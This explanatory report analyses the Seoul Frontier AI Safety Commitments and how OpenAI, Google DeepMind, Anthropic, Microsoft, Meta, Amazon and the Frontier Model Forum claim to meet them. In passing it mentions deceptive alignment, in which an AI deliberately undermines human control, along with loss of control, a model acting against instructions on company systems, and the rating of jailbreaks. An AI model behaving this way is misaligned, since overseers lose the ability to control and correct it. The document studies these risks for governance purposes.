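# How AI companies and the Frontier Model Forum say the Seoul AI safety commitments have been fulfilled

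## What the companies promised at the Seoul summit

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises by AI companies about severe risks from their most advanced models. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted together. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company was to explain which severe risks it tracks, at what point they become intolerable, and what it will do then. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have all published frameworks, which they present as meeting this promise.

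### Signatories and deadline

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (including Google DeepMind), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Most are American, and the others are from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

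On 7 February 2025, the UK government added four companies to its official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The four joined shortly before the deadline, the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February.

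When they signed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies of this kind, and the Seoul commitments in effect asked the rest of the industry to write their own. In September 2024 the British government repeated the deadline and announced a conference in San Francisco where companies and researchers could work on the drafts (*UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, 2024). By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

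### Assessing risk and setting thresholds

AGORA's archive of AI governance documents includes the full text of the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes: companies manage risks effectively, are accountable for doing so, and are appropriately transparent to outsiders.

In Paragraph I, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life cycle, which means before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what a model can do, the context in which they develop and deploy it, and how well existing safeguards work. They should also consider results from outside evaluators and governments, as appropriate.

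In paragraph II, the companies promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately mitigate it. They must check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. A footnote lets them define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment context or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

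Suppose a company fears that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could set a capability threshold, which specifies an ability, such as giving a person with basic scientific training real help in producing a known biological agent. Or it could set a risk threshold, which limits the harm itself, such as requiring that the model's release not raise the yearly chance of a successful attack by more than one in ten thousand. The company then applies mitigations, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring use, restricting access and protecting the model's weights (its numerical parameters) from theft. Some users will still get past the refusals, and the risk that remains after all these measures is the residual risk. In an invented example, if the model would add a yearly chance of one in a thousand without safeguards, and the safeguards stop nineteen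 attacks in twenty, the residual risk is one in twenty thousand, which is under the limit. If they stop only half, the residual risk is one in two thousand, which exceeds it.

Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite the American aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they concern harm directly, but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommend defining risk thresholds, using them to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then making decisions mainly by testing for those capabilities. Companies have mostly gone straight to testing for capabilities. *Intolerable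 Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind in published frameworks.

### The promise to stop

In Paragraph III, companies promise to say how they will identify and implement measures to keep risks within the thresholds, including changes to a system's behaviour and strong security for unreleased model weights.

In paragraph IV, the companies promise to set out the procedure they will follow when a model meets or exceeds a threshold. They may continue to develop or deploy the model only if they judge that the residual risk will stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, they commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This covers development as well as release, so a company that goes on training such a model without releasing it has not complied. The commitment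 makes no exception for a company whose competitors are developing something equally dangerous.

The force of the commitment in paragraph IV still depends on two judgements that the company makes for itself: where the threshold lies and whether the residual risk is below it. The second is harder than it looks for companies that define thresholds by capability. A content filter or a monitoring team may stop people from misusing a model, but the model keeps the capability and so remains above the threshold. These companies therefore can't apply the commitment literally. They have to decide whether their safeguards are adequate for a model that has already crossed the threshold, and paragraph IV doesn't define "adequate".

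### Investment, accountability and transparency

In Paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to meet the preceding commitments, through better risk assessment, better-defined thresholds, and checks on whether mitigations still work. They also promise to contribute to emerging best practice and international standards and to take them into account.

In paragraph VI, the companies promise to adhere to paragraphs I to V and to support this with internal governance, clear roles and responsibilities, and sufficient resources.

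In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement the first six paragraphs. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed to this exception as a limit on the transparency pledge. Companies should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, including their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

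In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain how governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of each company's models, the adequacy of its safety framework, and whether the company follows that framework.

Apart from the numbered paragraphs, signatories affirmed a list of current best practices:

- internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses;
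- work towards information sharing;
- investment in cybersecurity and protection against insider threats, to guard unreleased model weights;
- incentives for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities;
- tools that let users tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated;
- public reporting of models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
- research on societal risks;
- development of AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.

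### Where the wording leaves room

The companies say they "will" set thresholds, but only that the thresholds "should" have input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate". No one else is assigned to decide when government input is appropriate, so the company decides. The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements, but there was little to align with. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which reported the close of the summit, announced that 27 nations had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is acceptable. Britain's AI Safety Institute was still treating the matter as open when it planned the San Francisco conference. AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) listed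 "Who should set thresholds and why?" among the topics for submissions.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which they define as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. That threshold rises as models improve, so a signatory whose models trail the leaders can argue that it has no frontier model to assess. The commitments do not define "severe risks", so each company also decides which dangers its framework covers.

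Under the commitments, companies' approaches to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future", provided they publish updates and give their reasons. On a narrow reading, this lets a company improve its tests or redraw a threshold as the science develops. But the clause describes those approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", so on a broad reading a company could revise the paragraphs themselves, including the promise to stop, if it explains the change publicly. The narrow reading seems more natural, since a promise that a company can rewrite at will hardly binds it, but the wording allows either.

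The commitments do not mention internal deployment, where a company uses a model for its own work without releasing it. Zach Stein-Perlman regretted this omission in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Paragraph I covers the whole life cycle, so internal use is in scope, but no company had to address it explicitly. Stein-Perlman also observed that a company could meet the terms of each paragraph without settling where its thresholds lie or whether its mitigations suffice, the two things that matter most and are hardest to write into a common commitment.

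Outside checking is also optional. Under paragraph VIII, companies explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company can comply by saying that it involves none. The text names no one to judge whether signatories have kept their commitments and sets no penalty for breaking them. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report prepared for the summits, welcomed the commitments in the government's press release but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. In February 2026 there was still no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

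### Three senses of "fulfilled"

In the opening text, companies promise to develop and deploy their models responsibly, in accordance with the commitments, and "to demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework". This wording gives industry a real basis for treating publication as the agreed form of proof. In several paragraphs, companies also promise to write something down. A company that publishes its thresholds, its planned mitigations, its procedure for a breach and how it involves outsiders has done most of what paragraphs II, III and VIII require, and the first part of paragraph IV.

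The remaining promises concern what a company does after it publishes its framework: assess each new model, invest in better methods, adhere to the commitments and hold back any model that is too dangerous. A framework published in February 2025 cannot show how the company treated a model it trained a year later.

"Fulfilled" can therefore mean that a company published a framework on time, that the framework covers what the commitments require, or that the company follows it. Checking publication only requires comparing dates. Checking content requires a close reading of the framework against the commitments, and readers may differ about how much detail is enough. Adherence is harder to check from outside because most of the evidence is inside the company. California's Senate Bill 53, a state law on frontier AI, makes publication only one of several duties. In the passage that METR reproduces,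 a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework.

A company can also follow a framework that is too weak. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. The paper notes that it is often unclear to the public, board members and many employees whether companies follow their frameworks.

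Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. If a company promises only "appropriate" safeguards, almost any safeguard will satisfy the commitment, and even a reviewer with full access to the company would struggle to find a breach.

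## How six companies say their frameworks meet the promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had policies on severe risk before the Seoul summit, so they could claim that an existing document met the commitments. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon wrote theirs afterwards. All six frameworks were public by March 2025, when METR (2025) published an earlier edition of its comparison and counted twelve frameworks in all, the same total as in December.

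In the documents described here, none of the six companies explains how it has met each of the eight paragraphs of the Seoul commitments. They refer to the commitments in a sentence or a label, and the reader has to work out how the framework matches each paragraph.

### OpenAI: a policy that already existed

On the day of the summit, OpenAI (2024) described the new commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". It gave its Preparedness Framework as an example of the safety frameworks that signatories were pledging to publish. The framework dates from December 2023, five months before the summit, so on this view OpenAI had already met the commitment to publish one.

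OpenAI gave a fuller account on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI reports "progress" on the promises it made at Seoul and at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and "remains committed to fulfilling" them, but does not say that it has fulfilled them. The update has its own headings, though most of its content fits somewhere in the eight paragraphs.

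For paragraph I, on assessing risk, OpenAI says it tracks cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, "unknown unknowns", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It looks for the worst case by working out how someone could cause harm with a model, testing the full extent of the model's abilities, and bringing in outside experts and red-teamers. It scores each risk before and after applying safeguards. It does this before releasing any model but gives no schedule for tests before or during training, which paragraph I also covers "as appropriate".

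OpenAI's update covers Paragraph II, on thresholds, in the least detail. It identifies the thresholds only as "medium" and "high" and links to the framework that defines them. OpenAI does not explain how it chose the levels, why a "medium" risk is tolerable and a "high" one is not, or whether any government gave input. It also gives no example of a model that would pose an intolerable risk. It says only that a revised framework, due later in 2025, will refine the thresholds.

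For paragraph III, OpenAI says it can mitigate risks by restricting a model to trusted users, training it to refuse requests, removing dangerous data, monitoring use and acting against violations. It also cites its spending on cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights.

The update matches the commitments most closely on paragraph IV, the promise to stop. Under the rule then in force, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below after mitigation, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. For example, OpenAI could release a model that scored "high" for cyberattacks before safeguards if refusals and monitoring lowered the score to "medium". If the score stayed at "high", OpenAI could keep training the model but not release it. If the score after mitigation was "critical", the level above "high", OpenAI had to stop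 development too.

This rule covers both development and deployment, as paragraph IV does. Safeguards do not remove a model's dangerous capability, but the rule can still take them into account because OpenAI scores the model again with the safeguards in place. The result then depends on how well OpenAI judges its own safeguards, and the update does not explain how OpenAI judges them.

In Paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing and to contribute to best practice. On this point, OpenAI cites the planned revision and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2023. The Forum helped set up a $10 million AI Safety Fund.

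On internal governance, the subject of paragraph VI, OpenAI describes a preparedness team that studies dangerous capabilities and a Safety Advisory Group that reviews risk levels and advises the company's leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, is above both. It oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has resolved safety concerns, which makes it a real check on management, though an internal one.

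To show the transparency that paragraph VII requires, OpenAI lists its published system cards, which report on a model's tests, limitations and risks. The list includes cards for GPT-4o, o1, Sora and Operator. OpenAI promised to publish a card for deep research, its tool for long research tasks, before it would "expand access", which implies that some people were already using the tool without a published card.

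Paragraph VIII covers the role of outsiders in assessing the risks of particular models, the adequacy of the company's framework, and whether the company follows it. OpenAI says that the research organisations METR and Apollo Research helped to assess frontier risks, a network of outside red-teamers tested models, and the American and British AI safety institutes evaluated o1-preview and o1. On the framework's adequacy, it says only that "expert feedback" informed the coming revision. The update names no outsider who checks whether OpenAI follows the framework. It also doesn't say that there is none, although the commitments would have allowed that answer.

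The part on frontier risk fills only two of the update's seven pages. Much of the rest covers the best practices that signatories affirmed separately from the numbered paragraphs.

### Google DeepMind: a contribution to a common effort

Google DeepMind also had a framework before the summit, but it emphasizes this less. On 20 May 2024, the day before the summit opened, *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024) presented the first version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework as a contribution to discussions about shared approaches to risk management.

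Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the launch statement, mentions Seoul once, near the end. The company writes that the commitments "marked an important step towards this collective effort" and that it hopes its new version "contributes further to that progress". The timing fits the deadline, but the company does not claim there that the framework fulfils the commitments.

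Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it works out how a model could cause severe harm in a given field, then identifies the minimum capability the model would need to play a part in that harm. In a report for an OECD transparency scheme, Google describes two sets of levels, one for misuse by people and one for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

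When a model reaches a misuse level, Google DeepMind develops safeguards and writes a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. An internal governance body reviews the safety case, and the model goes on general release only if that body approves. This process matches the deployment half of paragraph IV. The launch statement contains no rule for halting development, and the approval condition does not obviously cover limited release or internal use. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share information with appropriate government authorities.

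The company also recommends that the whole field adopt a specific level of security for each capability level. It argues that one developer's protection of model weights is worth much less if others do not protect theirs. That is a good argument for common standards, but in paragraph III each company promises strong security for its own unreleased weights, whatever its competitors do.

Google DeepMind has revised the framework twice since. The third version added a capability level for harmful manipulation, as Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks* reported. Version 3.1, released on 17 April 2026, added a stricter security standard and a section on governance. A Substack analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rates this version an improvement overall, but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on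 internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

### Anthropic: a list of labelled practices

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any of the other five companies had a framework, so it could have made the same argument as OpenAI. Instead, it uses its Transparency Hub, a web page last updated on 23 July 2026, to show how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. The page describes the company's practices by subject and lists the related pledges under each one. These lists do not separate the pledges Anthropic has kept from those it is still working on.

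Five entries carry the label of the Seoul commitments:

- the Responsible Scaling Policy, together with the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet legal requirements;
- the identification of risks, including thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research;
- internal and external risk assessments, with testing by METR and by the British and American government institutes;
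- the sharing of information about risks, through the Frontier Model Forum and with governments and academics;
- public reports, including system cards and the frameworks themselves.

Other entries carry the label "Seoul AI Business Pledge", which is a separate set of promises.

Anthropic's entry, the last of the five, goes furthest beyond publishing a framework. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its systems and explains its decision on whether to continue developing and deploying them. Independent third parties review these reports. Readers can learn from them some of what the company did after it wrote its policy.

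Anthropic's labels do not specify which of the eight paragraphs a practice serves, so the reader cannot tell from them whether the company is claiming to have met the promise on thresholds, the promise to stop, or something looser. The entry on the Responsible Scaling Policy explains that Anthropic adds safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, but does not mention what happens if no safeguard is good enough.

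The list also leaves out practices that clearly belong on it, so Anthropic seems to claim less under the Seoul heading than it could. Cybersecurity has no Seoul label, although paragraph III calls for strong protection of unreleased weights. Neither does corporate governance, which paragraph VI covers. The anonymous channel for employees to report violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy is also unlabeled, even though it is one of the few practices on the page that bear directly on adherence.

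### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon: documents written after the pledge

Microsoft links its framework most directly to the Seoul commitments. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, "has its genesis in" them. The framework tracks three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with destructive cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy, which includes doing AI research without human help.

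Microsoft rates a model low, medium, high or critical on each capability. A model rates medium if it gives some assistance to someone with a doctorate who is developing a known weapon, and high if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to someone with only a general scientific education. Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium. A high or critical rating leads to further review and mitigation, after which Microsoft tests the model again to see whether it now rates medium or below. If the company cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk, it will "pause development and deployment" until mitigation methods improve, a commitment very close to paragraph IV. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release.

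Two months later, Microsoft repeated the promise to pause in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The February 2026 version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* retains the promise, the sentence about Seoul and the four risk levels. The new version adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the tracked capabilities but sets no thresholds for either, so neither has a defined point at which it would trigger the pause. Microsoft is still researching how to test for these capabilities and how much risk to accept.

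The larger change is in which models the framework covers. In 2025 Microsoft screened any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or otherwise expected to have them, and any model whose initial training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In 2026 it screens models that fall under frontier AI laws, such as the European Union's AI Act and those of California and New York, and models that it has substantially retrained. Outsiders can check whether a model meets a legal definition more easily than they can check what a company expects of it. But the Seoul commitments define frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models in existence, and a legal definition may not change as those models advance.

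Some schedules have become looser. Microsoft still screens covered models every six months, but it now repeats the deeper assessment only when a model's risk profile changes materially, rather than at least every six months. It also reviews its framework every twelve months instead of every six. But it now commits to publishing any material revision within 30 days.

When Meta (2025) announced its Frontier AI Framework, it called the framework "in line with the commitment we made" at Seoul. Version 1.1 of the framework, dated 3 February 2025, uses similar words to introduce its scope, which it takes almost directly from the Seoul definition of frontier AI (Meta, 2025).

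Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons or the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and describes scenarios that could lead to them. If a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, the model reaches the "critical" threshold and Meta stops development. If the model would give significant help but not enable the whole scenario, it reaches the "high" threshold, and Meta does not release it unless mitigations reduce the risk to "moderate".

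The label "Stop development" resembles the Seoul text, but it applies only under narrow conditions. Meta defines "uniquely" to mean that the scenario would not occur without that model. If a competitor had already released a model with the same abilities, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the scenario. Paragraph IV has no such exception. Meta could also resume development after a pause if it found another obstacle between the scenario and the catastrophe. It would add new scenarios to the framework and test the model against them.

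Meta replaced this framework on 7 April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and announced the change the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Neither document mentions Seoul. According to the change log, the measure for a critical model changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

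Meta's rule has changed less than its labels, though the new version drops the explicit instruction to stop, which was the part that most resembled paragraph IV. The old version already allowed Meta to proceed once it had adequate mitigations. Under the new one, Meta will continue developing a critical model only if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The new version is stricter in some respects. It adds loss of control as a risk, requires a published report for each frontier release, and for most purposes replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to", a much lower threshold.

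Meta also gives an example of what it would accept as adequate mitigation, a term the commitments don't define. On one test of questions relevant to biological weapons, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers use typical techniques for getting around its safeguards. The figures are illustrative, and Meta may raise them for more dangerous models.

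In May 2024, Amazon said it was "proud to endorse" the commitments (AWSInsider, 2024). AWSInsider interpreted them as requiring companies to stop developing any system they cannot make safe. Amazon calls its Frontier Model Safety Framework "consistent with" its endorsement and cites the official text in a footnote, but the framework's own rule is less strict than AWSInsider's interpretation.

Amazon's framework has three "Critical Capability Thresholds". A model crosses the first if it could guide someone without specialist knowledge through reliably making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the second, for cyberattacks, if it enables a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. It crosses the third, for AI research, only if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of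 frontier models that pose severe risks.

Amazon tests its models during training and before release. If a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards are inadequate, Amazon will not deploy it until it has better ones, and senior executives review the results before deciding on a launch. Paragraph IV covers both development and deployment, but Amazon does not promise in its framework to halt development, so it could keep training a model it considered too dangerous to release. Amazon also refers in places to "public" deployment, so it is unclear whether the rule would prevent the company from using such a model internally.

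### Three kinds of claim

One clear strength of OpenAI's argument from an older policy is that the company adopted the policy before it faced any deadline. But OpenAI did not write the Preparedness Framework to answer the Seoul text, so the argument depends on showing that the two match, which OpenAI's update does only in part. A company that argues this way also has to make the case again whenever it rewrites the policy. Google DeepMind's position is similar, except that it presents its framework as a contribution to the common effort and does not say whether the framework fulfils the commitments.

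Microsoft, Meta and Amazon offer the easiest evidence to check, because each promised a framework and, after signing, published a new one that cites the promise. The Frontier Model Forum describes the wider pattern the same way, saying that more than a dozen companies published frameworks after they signed. A citation shows why a company wrote its framework, but not whether the contents meet the promise. Amazon's framework was a response to Seoul but has no rule on development, while OpenAI's predated Seoul and had one. A company can also drop the citation, as Meta did after fourteen months.

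Anthropic's list is the only one of the three forms that a company can update without rewriting its framework, and the only one that routinely directs readers to evidence of what the company has done since. It is also the hardest to test, because labeling a practice as related to the commitments does not show that the practice is enough to fulfill them.

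## The Frontier Model Forum's standard and the case for voluntary self-assessment

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that its member companies fund and govern. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. The Forum's *Membership* page lists no others, and the Forum named the same six in May 2026. Each member has one representative on the board, usually someone who works on policy or governance. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives its revenue as $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025.

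In August 2024, the Frontier Model Forum reported that every member had signed the Seoul commitments. It said its goal was "to inform and educate, not to lobby".

To join the Forum, a company must publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating frontier risks. It must also support outside research, commit to funding the Forum for at least three years, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's deployment. These conditions give the Forum some leverage when a company applies, but they include no procedure for rechecking or expelling members.

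### Five components

On 8 November 2024, three months before the deadline, the Forum published a brief, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Only a handful of companies had a framework by then, and the Forum hoped the brief would help the others write one. It called the contents a preliminary consensus among its members and accepted that other approaches might also meet the commitments. Footnotes link each component to numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text.

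| Component | What a framework should contain | Seoul paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | The severe risks it covers, and how the company finds them | I |
| Thresholds | Capability or risk thresholds, with the reasons for choosing them | II |
| Assessment | How and when the company tests whether a model has crossed a threshold | I, II |
| Mitigation | Safeguards for each threshold, and what the company does if they fall short | III, IV, V |
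| Governance | Internal compliance, oversight, updates and transparency | VI, VII, VIII |

The brief is more concrete than the commitments in some places. For example, it suggests possible intervals for assessing risk, such as each time the relevant capabilities grow by a factor of two, four or six. It is looser on governance. Companies promise in paragraph VI of the commitments to adhere to the earlier paragraphs, but under the brief a framework "may list" the company's arrangements for internal compliance, "to the extent feasible".

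The most important difference concerns paragraph IV, the promise to stop. In the Forum's version, a company without effective safeguards commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until it has them. Restricting development is weaker than stopping it, and "such as" makes restriction only one example of what the company might do. A table in the same brief is closer to the Seoul text because it includes a commitment to pause, but the pause applies to "development or deployment to the public". The "or" may just cover models at different stages, but it could also let a company hold back a release and continue training.

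Both versions refer to public deployment, so they do not cover models that a company uses only internally. Suppose a company finishes training a model, finds that it cannot make the model safe to release, and uses it to write code for its successor. The company is no longer developing the first model and has not deployed it to the public, so it satisfies the Forum's wording. The model could still do damage if someone stole its weights or if it acted against instructions on the company's own systems. The word "deploy" in paragraph IV is not limited to public deployment, so the company would struggle to argue that it had complied with that paragraph.

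### Shared methods

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the Forum compared the main types of threshold in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The Forum considers the computing power used in training a crude proxy for danger, useful mainly as a first filter. Like Koessler and colleagues, it thinks risk thresholds are still too hard to estimate, and regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise. At the summit, it hosted a side event on harmonising frameworks, where panellists discussed core components, open design questions and steps towards global standards.

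Four technical reports followed between April and August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum argued when introducing them that common methods would allow meaningful comparisons between companies' assurances about their models. One of the reports, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), discusses the baseline against which a company should measure a model's risk. A company can use a fixed baseline, such as the situation in 2023, or count only the marginal risk, meaning what its model adds to what is already possible. A fixed baseline is consistent but may put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals have weaker safeguards.

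Counting only marginal risk can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". In a hypothetical example, four companies may each add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. They release models in turn, and each model adds 1 in 20,000 to the risk already created by the earlier ones. Every company stays within its limit, but together the models add 1 in 5,000, twice what any one company is allowed to add.

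All six members took marginal risk or competitors' behaviour into account in some way. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if another company had released a comparable system without similar protections. It had to first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and also had to disclose the change and remain more protective than the other company. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for a model's risk before mitigation but had a similar clause for its safeguards. Google wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The Forum left the choice of baseline open, although paragraph IV makes no allowance for what competitors do.

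In its August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum describes three ways companies can use outside assessors. Assessors can confirm a company's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining the reasoning that leads from the results to a decision. They can apply their own methods, including attempts to break a model's safeguards. They can also supply expertise the company lacks, for example in biosecurity. The Forum advises that an assessor may need a near-identical version of the model to repeat a test, along with a full record of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules.

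Nearly all of this is optional. Developers may bring in outsiders "where appropriate", choosing the timing and depth they judge most useful. The outsiders complement internal processes without replacing them. The Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable for models near or past a capability threshold, but does not make it a minimum requirement even then. It also allows a sufficiently independent team inside the company to carry out one type of assessment.

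The report mainly concerns whether a model is safe and whether the company's tests are sound. It excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance, and contains little about whether a company follows its framework. In November 2024 the Forum had written that future briefs might describe how third parties could assess this. No later title in the Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, is specifically about that.

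One of the Forum's two programmes is the AI Safety Fund, now worth $12 million, which has awarded about $9 million in two rounds. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. The Forum took over the fund after its first administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so an industry body now manages money meant partly for independent evaluations.

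Under the other programme, a March 2025 agreement, members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, the Forum reports that the exchange led to concrete safety and security improvements in its first year, but gives no examples. Members may use the information for nine purposes, including improving safeguards, tests and incident response, but checking whether other members follow their frameworks is not one of them. This restriction probably makes companies more candid, but it also means that a member that learns of a rival's lapse cannot use the information to hold the rival to its framework.

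Much of the Forum's 2026 work is about cyberattacks. In February it published a technical report on managing advanced cyber risks, and later it published *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. A jailbreak is a reproducible technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The framework rates each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to discover and use. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If they do, outsiders will have a better way to judge a company's claim that a particular jailbreak is minor.

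By July 2026 the Forum had published eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports, and none of the titles suggests a verdict on a member's compliance. In June 2025 it stated that all its members had a framework, but this shows only that they had published one. The Forum's mandates are to identify best practices, advance the science and help share information. It does not claim to be a regulator, so its silence about a member's conduct is no sign of approval. Publishing a finding against a member would also be awkward, because members fund the Forum and sit on its board.

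### The case for voluntary rules, and the objections

In its *FMF Response* (2025) to a White House request for ideas on AI policy, the Forum called the science of AI safety "still nascent", with many open questions about how to test models and reduce their risks. A regulator that made a test compulsory now might choose a bad one.

But an immature science weakens self-assessment too. If nobody can measure residual risk reliably, a company's finding that the risk is acceptable is also unreliable, and the company has a commercial reason to reach that finding. A law also does not have to prescribe tests. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but leaves the choice of tests largely to them. The Forum wants the government to invest in the science, especially through the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the national laboratories.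 This would improve future rules and self-assessments, but it does not settle who should check the companies in the meantime.

The Forum also points out that companies' internal teams understand their systems in depth, while few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. But companies lack relevant knowledge about some of the gravest risks. The Forum told the White House that the government has expertise and intelligence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that "does not exist outside of government".

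A company can know its product well and still be a biased judge of it. According to *Frontier AI auditing*, a proposal for rigorous outside audits, frontier AI gets less independent scrutiny than aviation, consumer products or finance. Companies in those industries also know their products well. The Forum prefers voluntary evaluations by government experts before and after a model's release. These would supply the missing knowledge, but a company could still refuse access or release the model whatever the experts find.

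Another argument is that fixed rules become outdated quickly. In November 2024 the Forum saw no broad consensus on whether frameworks should cover increasingly autonomous systems. Seven months later it listed advanced autonomous behaviour as one of three areas where consensus was emerging. A law based on the areas of consensus in November 2024 would have left it out. Thresholds for computing power can also become outdated, because better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation than expected.

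However, the freedom to update a framework quickly also lets a company weaken it, and Meta's new version dropped the explicit instruction to stop. A law can permanently require companies to follow a framework while leaving the details open to revision. The Forum's own discussion of baselines supports common rules, since the Forum warns there that companies may be unable to sustain a fixed standard of risk without industry-wide or international standards.

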